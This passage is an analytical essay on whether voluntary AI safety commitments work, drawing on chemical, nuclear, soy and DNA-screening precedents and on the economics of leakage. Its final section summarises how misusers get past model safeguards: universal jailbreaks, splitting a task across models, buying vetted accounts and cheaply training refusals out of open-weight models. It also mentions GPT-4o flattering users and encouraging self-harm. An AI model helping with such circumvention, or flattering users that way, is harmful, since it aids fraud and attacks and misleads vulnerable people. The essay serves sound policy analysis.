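The industry improved faster after 1990 than before, but the speed-up came from firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to firms that hadn't joined. If so, it raised standards among non-members but not among members. The more it improved non-members, the worse the programme would look in a comparison of the two groups. The same could happen with AI commitments if they put pressure on outside developers.

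Later estimates, which correct more strongly for selection, suggest that Responsible Care did worse on pollution and better on accidents. Between 1988 and 2001, joining the program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside it, while the average plant's pollution fell by 4% a year. But joining also seems to have prevented 0.7 to 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the method. One possible explanation is that a firm bears much of the damage from an explosion at its own plant, but most of the harm from its routine emissions falls on other people. Members may have followed the advice that benefited them and ignored the rest. An AI code might likewise do more to prevent the theft of a company's models than to prevent harm to people outside the company.

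### When the auditors arrived

According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), members of the chemical association at first only assessed themselves. From 1996 they could volunteer for peer review, which covered management systems but not emissions or violations of the law. In 2002 the association announced that outside auditors would check its members. From 2005 every member had to let accredited auditors inspect its headquarters and some of its facilities. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years.

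King thinks his work with Lenox helped bring about the reform. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credited their research with a direct role. He also argues there that effective programmes need an impartial check on compliance, backed by pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

The audits had no measurable effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare how members' and non-members' emissions changed after 2005, which removes any constant difference between the groups. On average they found no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same method to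 study accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

The explanation may be that auditors certified only that a firm had a management system and was making progress towards goals it had chosen itself. According to Vidovic and colleagues' earlier paper, laws and regulations also covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, compared with 13% in 1988, so non-members were legally required to do most of what members did.

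ISO 14001 also certifies management systems, and it has a better record than Responsible Care, even on pollution. Vidovic and colleagues reviewed the research, and in the two studies they considered most systematic, certified facilities had cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. One difference between the programmes is why participants join. Facilities seek ISO certification because they or their customers want it. Chemical firms had to accept Responsible Care to belong to their trade association, and some may have cared mainly about the association's lobbying.

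The chemical industry's experience suggests that what the 2026 Accord's outside auditors measure matters a great deal. They could confirm that a company has a procedure for finding dangerous abilities in its models, much as the chemical auditors confirmed that a firm had a system, but this would reveal little about risk. An audit would reveal much more if the auditors tried to break the safeguards and reported how long it took.

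### Where peer pressure worked

Defenders of self-regulation often point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. Simpson and colleagues use regulatory documents, incident statistics, expert assessments and case histories to draw four lessons for AI from nuclear power and four from aviation.

Evidence of this kind can show how companies put pressure on each other, but it can't be used to compare members with outsiders, because every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Plants became safer after 1979, but they also had a stricter regulator and better equipment, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

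Still, there are good reasons to think the pressure was real. King and Lenox note that INPO had far fewer members than Responsible Care. Regulation also limited competition between INPO's members, so a company lost little by helping another run its plant better. Above all, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed INPO. INPO could be polite to its members because they knew it could go to the commission if they ignored it. It twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one of these cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

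Nuclear operators also share the cost of major accidents. In a discussion of AI and insurance, Reddy describes the Price-Anderson Act, which requires each operator to buy as much private insurance as it can get. If a major accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators have to contribute. Each can therefore lose money because of another company's badly run reactor, and has a reason to watch how the others behave.

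Airlines compete much harder than nuclear companies, but an airline gives away little by telling the others about a near miss, and the warning may save them from an accident. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator usually does not penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. This encourages people to report problems that would otherwise stay hidden.

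Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few leading companies, but the two industries have little else in common. The AI companies compete fiercely, and none of them loses anything when a rival's model causes harm. No regulator can close a laboratory on the advice of the Accord's members. The six signatories would have to pressure each other mainly through embarrassment, which would have little effect on outside developers because they don't attend the meetings.

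### How the White House signatories scored

Chemical firms had to report their emissions whether or not they joined Responsible Care. AI developers had no such duty when the White House commitments began, so researchers have mostly had to score what companies chose to publish.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight promises of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. They applied these to all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, and accepted as evidence only documents the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The disagreements came partly from vague wording in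 the promises.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, and the rest scored no higher. Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had only had about five months to comply, compared with at least fifteen for the others.

The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Its members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other signatories. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September.

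These two findings are nearly the same, because all six Forum members signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, the same as the lowest scorer in the September group. One company is weak evidence, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early led to better conduct. The Forum may have helped its members, since it publishes guidance on keeping such commitments. But part of the members' lead comes from the scoring method, because the researchers gave a point for sharing information about risks largely based on Forum membership.

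Selection could account for most of the rest. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' existing practices better matched the promises. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts attack GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do this kind of testing. A point for such testing shows that OpenAI kept its promise, but not that the promise changed its behavior.

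Scores varied even more between promises than between companies:

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that make neither got the points automatically; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero, and none got full marks |

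A zero in the last row is hard to interpret. A company may have excellent security and say nothing about it, because a detailed description would help thieves. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. The zeros for reporting flaws are more damning. A reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it, so a company that offers one has a strong reason to advertise it.

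Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market those models.

The researchers were fairly generous where a promise was vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. They were strict in requiring public proof, because the companies had not agreed to publish any except under the promise on public reporting. A low score can therefore mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing proof. All 16 companies had signed, so the scores don't measure how outside developers behaved.

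### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments allow a slightly better test because the promised safety frameworks had a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. If the promise mattered, signatories that still had no framework should have produced one shortly before then.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks before they signed. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* records new ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 around the time of the Paris summit. Five companies on two continents are unlikely to have chosen the same few weeks by coincidence, so the summit deadline probably affected at least the timing. This is some of the best evidence that an AI commitment has changed what signatories did, though some of the five might have published a framework later without it.

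Other signatories missed the deadline by more than a year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, sixteen months after the Paris summit. It lists Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, as having no published framework and recommends that Mistral publish a full one.

Publishing a framework is easier than keeping the rest of the promise. The institute finds that the frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Its reviewers also criticise leading companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause development.

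Since January 2026, publishing a safety framework has been weaker evidence that a company takes a voluntary promise seriously. California's SB 53, which took effect that month, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). New York has passed a similar law. The same thing happened with Responsible Care. When the law began to require what members had promised under its codes, their good conduct no longer showed that the promise worked.

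### Grading signatories and outsiders together

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades some developers that did not sign at Seoul. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to whistleblower protection. Seven independent experts read the evidence and graded each company in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

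| Developer | Signed at Seoul | Answered the institute's survey | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | yes | yes | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | yes | yes | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | no | no | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | yes | no | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | no | no | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | yes | no | 0.33 | F |

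The seven Seoul signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, average 0.67, but this gap looks more like selection than an effect of signing. The three highest-scoring companies had frameworks before Seoul, and the other four signatories average 0.80. Alibaba scores higher than two signatories, and Mistral, which signed, scores lowest. Alibaba and DeepSeek also signed a separate set of Chinese commitments in December 2024. With only two non-signatories, all of these averages are weak evidence.

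Disclosure itself also raises a company's score on the index. The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places, and answering it is one of the indicators. Adhering to the Seoul commitments and signing the European Union's code of practice are also indicators, so signatories score higher partly because they signed. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reasonably decline to endorse the call and still test its models well.

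On a rough comparison, the signatories are much more open than the outsiders but hardly less harmful. Their letter grades for information sharing convert to an average of about 1.8, compared with 0.9 for the outsiders. For current harms, the averages are about 1.3 and 1.2. The current harms grade includes tests of how the models behave, such as whether they refuse dangerous requests, as well as the companies' handling of privacy, incidents and military work. Alibaba gets a C- in this area, ahead of Meta's D-, while xAI and Mistral both fail.

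Open-weight developers are at a disadvantage on at least one indicator, which measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. Developers can hardly prevent this once they have released the weights. The lower score reflects a risk, but it results from the decision to publish, and thorough testing beforehand would barely change it.

The institute acknowledges it can't verify what companies tell it and often can't distinguish poor practice from poor transparency. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they disclose too little.

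King and Lenox could make a better comparison because the law required members and non-members to report the same chemicals, beginning before Responsible Care existed. The new state laws may eventually provide similar data for AI. SB 53 requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, whether or not they have signed any safety commitments. These reports could show whether signatories have fewer incidents than non-signatories of similar size. But reporting begins in 2026, so it won't show how companies behaved before they signed the White House or Seoul commitments. It also won't cover the small developers and anonymous modifiers who are furthest from any commitment.

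## How activity moves to firms outside a code

Even if every member of a code keeps its promises, some of the activity that members give up can continue at firms that never joined. A customer turned away by one supplier can try another, which may be less careful. Most research on this problem comes from environmental economics, because governments often tax or restrict pollution in one place but not in another.

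### The arithmetic of leakage

Suppose that a code makes its signatories cut a risky activity by *A* units. With a leakage rate of *L*, outside firms take up *L* × *A* of those units. If a unit does one unit of harm inside the code and *r* units outside it, the code removes *A* units of harm and creates *A* × *L* × *r* new ones. The difference is

fall in total harm = *A*(1 − *L* × *r*)

The code backfires when *L* × *r* is greater than 1.

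In an invented example, signatories give up 100 units of the activity, each of which did one unit of harm, *L* is 0.4 and *r* is 3. Forty units move outside and do 120 units of harm there, so total harm rises by 20. Someone who looked only at the signatories would see activity fall by 100, and someone who counted it everywhere but ignored how harmful it was would see it fall by 60.

The outcome changes quickly with either number. This table gives the change in total harm for every 100 units that signatories give up:

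| | *L* = 0.1 | *L* = 0.2 | *L* = 0.4 | *L* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | −95 | −90 | −80 | −60 |
| *r* = 1 | −90 | −80 | −60 | −20 |
| *r* = 2 | −80 | −60 | −20 | +60 |
| *r* = 3 | −70 | −40 | +20 | +140 |

For AI, *r* could be above or below 1. An outside developer that doesn't watch for abuse may let a fraudster work for longer, which raises *r*. If its model is also less capable, the fraud may be less convincing, which lowers *r*.

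Leakage is a problem mainly for promises to refuse, delay or restrict something that people want. Other promises should cause almost no leakage. For example, a signatory that makes its model less likely to delete a customer's files by mistake reduces harm without turning anyone away.

### How activity moves

Customers can move fastest. If a supplier refuses their business or raises prices to cover compliance, they can buy from someone else, sometimes the same day.

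Prices can shift activity even when no customer changes supplier. *Negative Leakage* (Fullerton, Karney and Baylis, 2011) mentions that if a country taxes carbon and burns less oil, the world price may fall and other countries may burn more. Similarly, if signatories slowed down and rented fewer AI chips, outside developers could probably rent them for less and might use more of them.

Investment and staff take longer to move. A company may keep running a regulated factory for years but build its next one elsewhere. An engineer who is tired of waiting for safety reviews may join a developer that has none. A study that ended a year after a code began would miss most of these moves.

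Estimates of leakage vary widely even for a single policy. For the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that limited emissions only in industrialised countries, Fullerton and colleagues cite rates from 10% to 130%. Estimates of about 20% were more typical when they wrote.

### When leakage is large

*Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie, 2007) models an industry in which only some firms have to pay for their pollution. All the firms sell the same product, and each knows that producing more will lower the price. A firm's pollution per unit of output is fixed, so it can pollute less only by producing less.

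When the regulated firms cut back, the price rises. Each exempt firm responds by producing a little more, say *x* units. In Fowlie's model, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, customers respond by buying *x* units less in total. If there are *m* exempt firms, they add *m* × *x* units between them, so the regulated firms must have cut (*m* + 1) × *x*. The leakage rate, measured in output, is therefore

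*L* = *m* / (*m* + 1)

One exempt firm replaces 50% of the lost output, four replace 80% and nine replace 90%. A single exempt firm doesn't replace all of it because the extra output would lower the price of everything it sells. When there are many exempt firms, each worries less about the price, and together they replace nearly all of the lost output. Fowlie concludes more generally that leakage tends to increase with competition.

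The number of regulated firms does not appear in the formula. If one of nine outside firms signs the code, leakage falls only from 90% to 89%, whereas if one of two signs, it falls from 67% to 50%. A new signatory still brings its own activity under the code, but it does little to reduce leakage until few outsiders remain.

Fowlie also shows that partial regulation can raise total pollution if the exempt firms are dirtier. If the firms within each group are alike, this happens when the exempt firms are more than 1 + 1/*m* times as dirty as the regulated ones, where *m* is the number of exempt firms. A single exempt firm would have to be more than twice as dirty, but nine would only have to be about 11% dirtier. If the exempt firms are much cleaner, exempting them can reduce pollution more than regulating every firm, because they take business from the dirty firms.

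The model assumes that exempt firms can expand as much as they like. That assumption fits downloadable AI models unusually well, since another copy costs almost nothing, although the user still needs hardware to run it. The model's other assumptions probably exaggerate leakage for AI. AI models differ in quality, so customers don't treat them as interchangeable, and a signatory can often add a safeguard without losing business.

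Fowlie then simulated a plan to charge California's power stations for carbon dioxide while exempting those in six neighbouring states. The simulation used data for every hour of 2004. The table shows total yearly emissions, in millions of tons, at a price of $25 per ton:

| Assumption about firms | No charge | All power stations pay | Only California's pay | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms hold back output to raise prices | 227.5 | 206.3 | 220.7 | 62% |
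| Perfect competition | 231.3 | 217.4 | 230.6 | 97% |

Leakage here is a ratio of tons of carbon dioxide, so it corresponds to *L* × *r* in the formula for total harm. At $10 per ton, leakage was 71% when large firms held back output. Under perfect competition it was 104%, so the plan would have raised emissions slightly. When firms in the model could also sell electricity in advance, which makes them compete harder, leakage was 65% and 75% at the two prices. In the published version of the paper, Fowlie (2009) concluded that the partial plan would achieve about a third of the reductions of a complete one, at more than twice the cost per ton.

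These rates are high partly because Fowlie assumed that customers would use the same amount of electricity at any price, so any power that California didn't generate had to come from elsewhere. The results also varied by time of day and year. When demand was low, the replacement power often came from coal plants in the Southwest, and total emissions could be higher than with no charge. An AI code could similarly reduce harm on average but increase the harm from one kind of misuse, if the people engaged in that misuse had an unusually dangerous alternative.

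### When leakage is negative

Rules can also reduce pollution among firms they don't cover. Fullerton and colleagues modelled an economy with two industries, one of which faces a rise in its carbon tax. Some customers switch to the other industry's product, which causes ordinary leakage. But the taxed firms also buy cleaner equipment, and some of the capital for it comes from the other industry, which shrinks and pollutes less.

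This effect requires that the two products aren't perfect substitutes, that firms can replace carbon with equipment, and that capital can move between the industries. The percentage change in the untaxed industry's pollution is

*w* × (*B* − *F*) × *t*

Here *t* is the percentage rise in the tax. *B* measures how easily buyers switch between the two products, and *F* measures how easily the taxed firms replace carbon with equipment. Both are elasticities, so if *B* is 1.5, a 1% change in relative prices shifts the ratio of purchases by 1.5%. The weight *w* is the taxed industry's share of all capital multiplied by carbon's share of that industry's costs.

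If each of those shares is one half, *w* is 0.25. A 10% tax rise then increases the other industry's pollution by almost 4% when *B* is 1.5 and *F* is zero. When *B* is 0.5 and *F* is 2, the same rise reduces that pollution by almost 4%. Leakage is negative whenever the taxed firms can change their methods more easily than their customers can switch suppliers.

Baylis, Fullerton and Karney (2013) used the same model in *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy* and found that negative leakage always leaves consumers worse off, before counting the benefits of less pollution, because both industries produce less. They also found that total pollution can rise only if buyers switch more easily than firms adapt and the untaxed industry uses more carbon relative to its capital than the taxed one.

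AI developers also compete for limited resources that can move between firms, especially skilled people and chips. If signatories used more chips to test and monitor their models, outside developers might have fewer chips for training new models. Hiring could have the opposite effect. If signatories hired safety researchers away from outside developers, those developers might release just as many models with less testing, which would raise *r*.

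### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

Brazil's Soy Moratorium is one of the best-studied voluntary codes that did not cover every firm. In 2006, a Greenpeace report linked three American grain traders to the clearing of Amazon rainforest. Within months, two trade associations whose members bought 90% of the soy grown in the Amazon agreed not to buy soy from newly cleared land. They later set July 2008 as the cut-off date for clearing. A working group of traders, campaigners and government agencies used satellite images and a property register to list the farms that broke the rule, and traders had to check the list before buying.

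The Brazilian government was also protecting the forest in those years, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have given the moratorium too much credit. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) used satellite data for points on a two-kilometre grid to compare clearing before and after 2006, both in the Amazon and in the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, where the moratorium didn't apply. It also compared land that suited soy with land that didn't. If the moratorium worked, clearing should have fallen most after 2006 on Amazon land suited to soy.

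The moratorium lowered the yearly rate of clearing on soy land in the Amazon by 0.66 ± 0.32 percentage points. Deforestation was 35% lower than it would have been without the moratorium, which saved about 18,000 ± 9,000 square kilometres of forest over ten years. Trends in the different areas had been similar before 2006, which makes the comparison more convincing. But the moratorium accounted for only about a quarter of the total fall in clearing there.

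Heilmayr and colleagues found no sign that the clearing had moved nearby. Soy land in the Cerrado close to the Amazon didn't lose forest faster than soy land farther away. Farmers didn't clear more in the parts of the Amazon that the working group left unmonitored, and soy farmers didn't clear more of their own land for other uses. They could not rule out displacement to more distant places, because comparisons between neighbouring regions could easily have missed clearing spread thinly over a very large area.

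Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, looked for this wider displacement with a model of world trade and land use. They simulated the years from 2011 to 2016 with and without the moratorium:

| | Hectares of forest |
|---|---|
| Saved where the moratorium applied | 409,000 |
| Cleared elsewhere in Brazil as a result | 215,000 (53%) |
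| Cleared abroad as a result | about 13,000 (3%) |
| Net saving | about 180,000 |

Very little deforestation moved abroad because soy production shifted to the United States, Brazil's main rival for Chinese customers, where farmers could grow more on existing farmland. Villoria and colleagues warn that the same might not be true of palm oil, which grows mainly in places that also have tropical forests.

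The simulation put nearly half of the domestic displacement inside the Amazon, while the satellite study found none in the Amazon's unmonitored areas. The simulated figure depends on assumptions about how farmers respond to prices, and the satellite study could have missed a small increase, so the true leakage rate may well lie between zero and 56%. Even at 56%, the moratorium saved a good deal of forest.

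The moratorium collapsed anyway. Soy farmers had long complained that it was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets landowners in the Amazon clear 20% of their land. The main soy-growing states passed laws that took tax benefits away from companies in the pact. *Sustainable soy* (Chandrasekhar, 2026) reports that the traders also faced an anti-cartel investigation. Mongabay's *Soy giants drop Amazon no-deforestation pledge as subsidies come under threat* (2026) reports that the largest buyers gave notice on 25 December 2025 that they would leave.

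In August 2026, Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the state laws but also ruled that the pact was constitutional. Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, cites an estimate that the end of the pact could cause up to 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over the next decade. Government treatment of members is usually a reason to join a club, but the states penalized members instead, and the code was vulnerable to this even though leakage was low.

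### DNA made to order

Companies that make DNA to order face a harder version of the leakage problem, because a dangerous customer needs only one careless supplier. Almost all their customers are legitimate, such as researchers developing medicines or crops. Companies that screen orders check both the requested sequence and the customer, and can refuse an order that might help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

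Screening of synthetic DNA orders drew considerable attention in 2006, after a supplier filled a journalist's test order that it should have questioned. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts that five major suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening method. A single order from before the consortium existed shows that there was a gap in screening, but it is weak evidence of how many suppliers would fill such an order today.

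According to the Center for Health Security (2025), many American DNA suppliers now screen voluntarily, but some American suppliers and many foreign ones do not. The Center describes the cost of screening as modest but says market conditions still favour companies that avoid it. An honest customer gets the same DNA either way, so a supplier that screens may struggle to charge more.

AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) is more optimistic about cost, citing cheap screening tools and rules that could suit different kinds of business. It also describes the market as fragmented and puts the American share of the world market at 55%. A rule that bound every American supplier could therefore fail to cover almost half of it.

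The signatories' market share is a poor guide to leakage here. Suppose companies with 90% of sales screened their orders. Most honest customers would never buy from the other companies, but a determined attacker could keep trying them until one accepted. *L* could be close to zero for ordinary orders and close to 1 for the few dangerous ones.

Gene synthesis suppliers could make it harder for refused customers to buy elsewhere by reporting the orders they refuse, since the next supplier otherwise has no warning. NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), a white paper for an American biotechnology commission, notes that federal guidance suggests reporting worrying orders to the FBI but that no law requires it. The government's guidance also differs from the gene synthesis consortium's, and both are voluntary.

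For a time, the American government tried to give buyers a reason to choose suppliers that screen. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how an executive order turned the voluntary guidance into a condition of federal funding and another order reversed this in 2025. A funding condition can steer honest researchers towards suppliers that screen, which makes screening more profitable, but it does little to stop an attacker who has no federal grant.

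### What predicts leakage

Leakage usually falls as signatories' market share rises, but that share has to be high in the places where the activity could move. The soy traders bought 90% of the Amazon's soy, yet Villoria and colleagues calculated that only 10% of Brazil's forests were in municipalities where committed traders bought at least three-quarters of the soy exports. Adding the traders' promises for the rest of Brazil would have raised that 10% to 13% and cut domestic leakage from 53% to 47%. A European rule covering every company that exports soy to the EU would have raised it to 15% and cut leakage to 43%.

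Firms that stay out may also differ from those that join. Cammelli, Carlson and Garrett found that more than half of the forest suitable for soy was not covered by the traders' promises, and called for more effort to recruit smaller traders that get less public attention. *Complex relationships between soybean trade destination and tropical deforestation* found that clearing stayed high in places that grew less soy and didn't sell it abroad. Those places may differ in other ways too, but a promise to foreign customers would probably have little effect on farmers who don't sell to them.

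For AI, coverage depends on how many outside developers offer a model good enough for the activity in question, so the signatories' share of paying customers would be a misleading measure. A code might cover nearly every model capable of a very difficult task but only a small fraction of those that can write a convincing scam email. Leakage should then be much lower for the difficult task, at least until outside models can do it too.

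Switching is also easier for some customers than for others. A soy farmer has to sell a whole harvest every year, usually to one of a few traders nearby, while someone ordering DNA may need only one parcel. A company that has built its product around one AI model may need weeks to test a replacement, but a scammer who needs a few hundred emails can change models in an afternoon.

Leakage also depends on whether buyers and regulators can see who complied. The moratorium's threat of lost customers worked only when someone could connect a cleared field to a particular farm. Heilmayr and colleagues found that the yearly rate of clearing fell by 1.53 percentage points where the working group monitored the land and the owner had registered it. They found no detectable effect on land that was neither monitored nor registered.

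Brazil's cattle trade shows how firms can comply with a commitment while still buying indirectly from suppliers that break its rules. Meatpackers began checking the ranches that sold to them directly, and those ranches cleared less forest. But ranchers who broke the rules could sell their cattle to compliant ranches, which then sold to the meatpackers. According to *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains*, this practice is widespread, and the meatpackers' promises have had little effect on overall deforestation.

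AI has a similar weakness, since many people use models through other companies' apps and may not know whose model they are using. Outsiders can test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but a business customer can't easily tell how carefully the developer checked the model for dangerous abilities before release. Requiring developers to publish an audit would help these customers choose.

More visibility would not stop every kind of leakage. A list of offending farms helped in the soy trade because influential buyers wanted to avoid deforestation. In AI misuse, however, the buyer is often the source of the danger, and a public list of careful developers would also help criminals see which ones to avoid.

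## How misuse moves to open-weight models

An AI developer that bans a criminal rarely learns what that person does next. The person may give up, get around the ban, or move to an open-weight model on a machine that nobody monitors. Only a move to another developer's model counts as leakage, and it is the hardest of these outcomes to observe.

### After a refusal

Suppose a fraudster asks a closed model for software that steals passwords. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, and separate filters screen prompts and responses. If the fraudster keeps trying, the developer may notice and close the account.

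Some people presumably stop there. Researchers know least about them, because criminals who give up have little reason to post about it.

Other misusers look for a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests. When FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, tested Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, it discovered universal jailbreaks by the hundred, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Both companies signed the Seoul commitments, so a misuser may not have to leave the signatories' models.

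A closed developer can fix a jailbreak after discovering it, and this seems to make a difference. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found users of criminal forums telling one another that easy public jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude had disappeared. New ones were expensive to develop because the company eventually closed the accounts. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* describes how some attackers instead break a task into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several models.

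A banned user can also buy a new account. ReliaQuest, another security firm, describes sellers who offer accounts and logins for the tiers that AI companies reserve for vetted security teams. Someone who buys one of these restricted logins stays on a signatory's model and faces fewer restrictions than an ordinary customer. The company would still record the original ban as successful.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

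Most of a closed model's protections depend on the developer's control of the servers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, go through what happens to them after a release:

| Protection | Closed service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Works until someone finds a jailbreak, which the developer can fix | Comes with the model, but users can train it away |
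| Filters on requests and answers | Run on the developer's servers | Users can leave them off |
| Monitoring, identity checks and bans | The developer sees requests and controls accounts | The developer sees nothing and has no accounts to close |
| Corrections and withdrawal | Reach every customer | Leave existing copies as they were |
| Keeping dangerous material out of the training data | The model never learns it | Still helps, though users can add some of it back |

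In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a better version, but people who preferred the faulty one would keep it.

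Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model is fairly cheap. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026. Only one person has to pay this, since that person can post the modified model for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. They argue that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them more burdensome.

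Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which this filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. One method needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it threw out many harmless documents. Another attempt, on gpt-oss, did not work. Filtering may suit biology better than hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

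Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's controls. Baptista and Chen list these controls as systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. A user who runs the model on their own hardware can leave out the screening and monitoring, so only the training remains, which they can remove for $1,200.

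The use of open-weight models is sometimes monitored. Many customers rent access from cloud companies that run the models for them, and those companies can watch for abuse and close accounts, much as developers of closed models can. To avoid this monitoring, someone who wants to misuse a model has to find a host that doesn't watch for abuse or obtain the hardware to run a private copy.

### What Z.ai's models would do

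In 2026 SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released on 16 June. The tests covered offensive hacking and biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2 was also only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in ability.

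The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a more mixed result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to build an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to attack a computer. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than other Chinese ones.

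GLM-5.2 has safeguards, but they seem to respond mainly to how a request is worded. A criminal who asks for an exploit without mentioning a victim will probably get help. The centre never removed the model's refusal training, so a determined misuser could get at least as much help as its results show.

The safeguards on the stronger GLM-5.3 did no better in tests by Anthropic. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on Claude models with safeguards on (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has an interest in making open models look reckless, but CAISI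 had also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.ai, is hard to classify as an outside developer because it signed the Seoul commitments but neither White House commitment. It promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, but published none for GLM-5.2. Misuse that moves from Claude to GLM therefore falls outside the White House commitments, but under the Seoul commitments the problem is that a signatory did not keep its promise.

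### Whether criminals have switched

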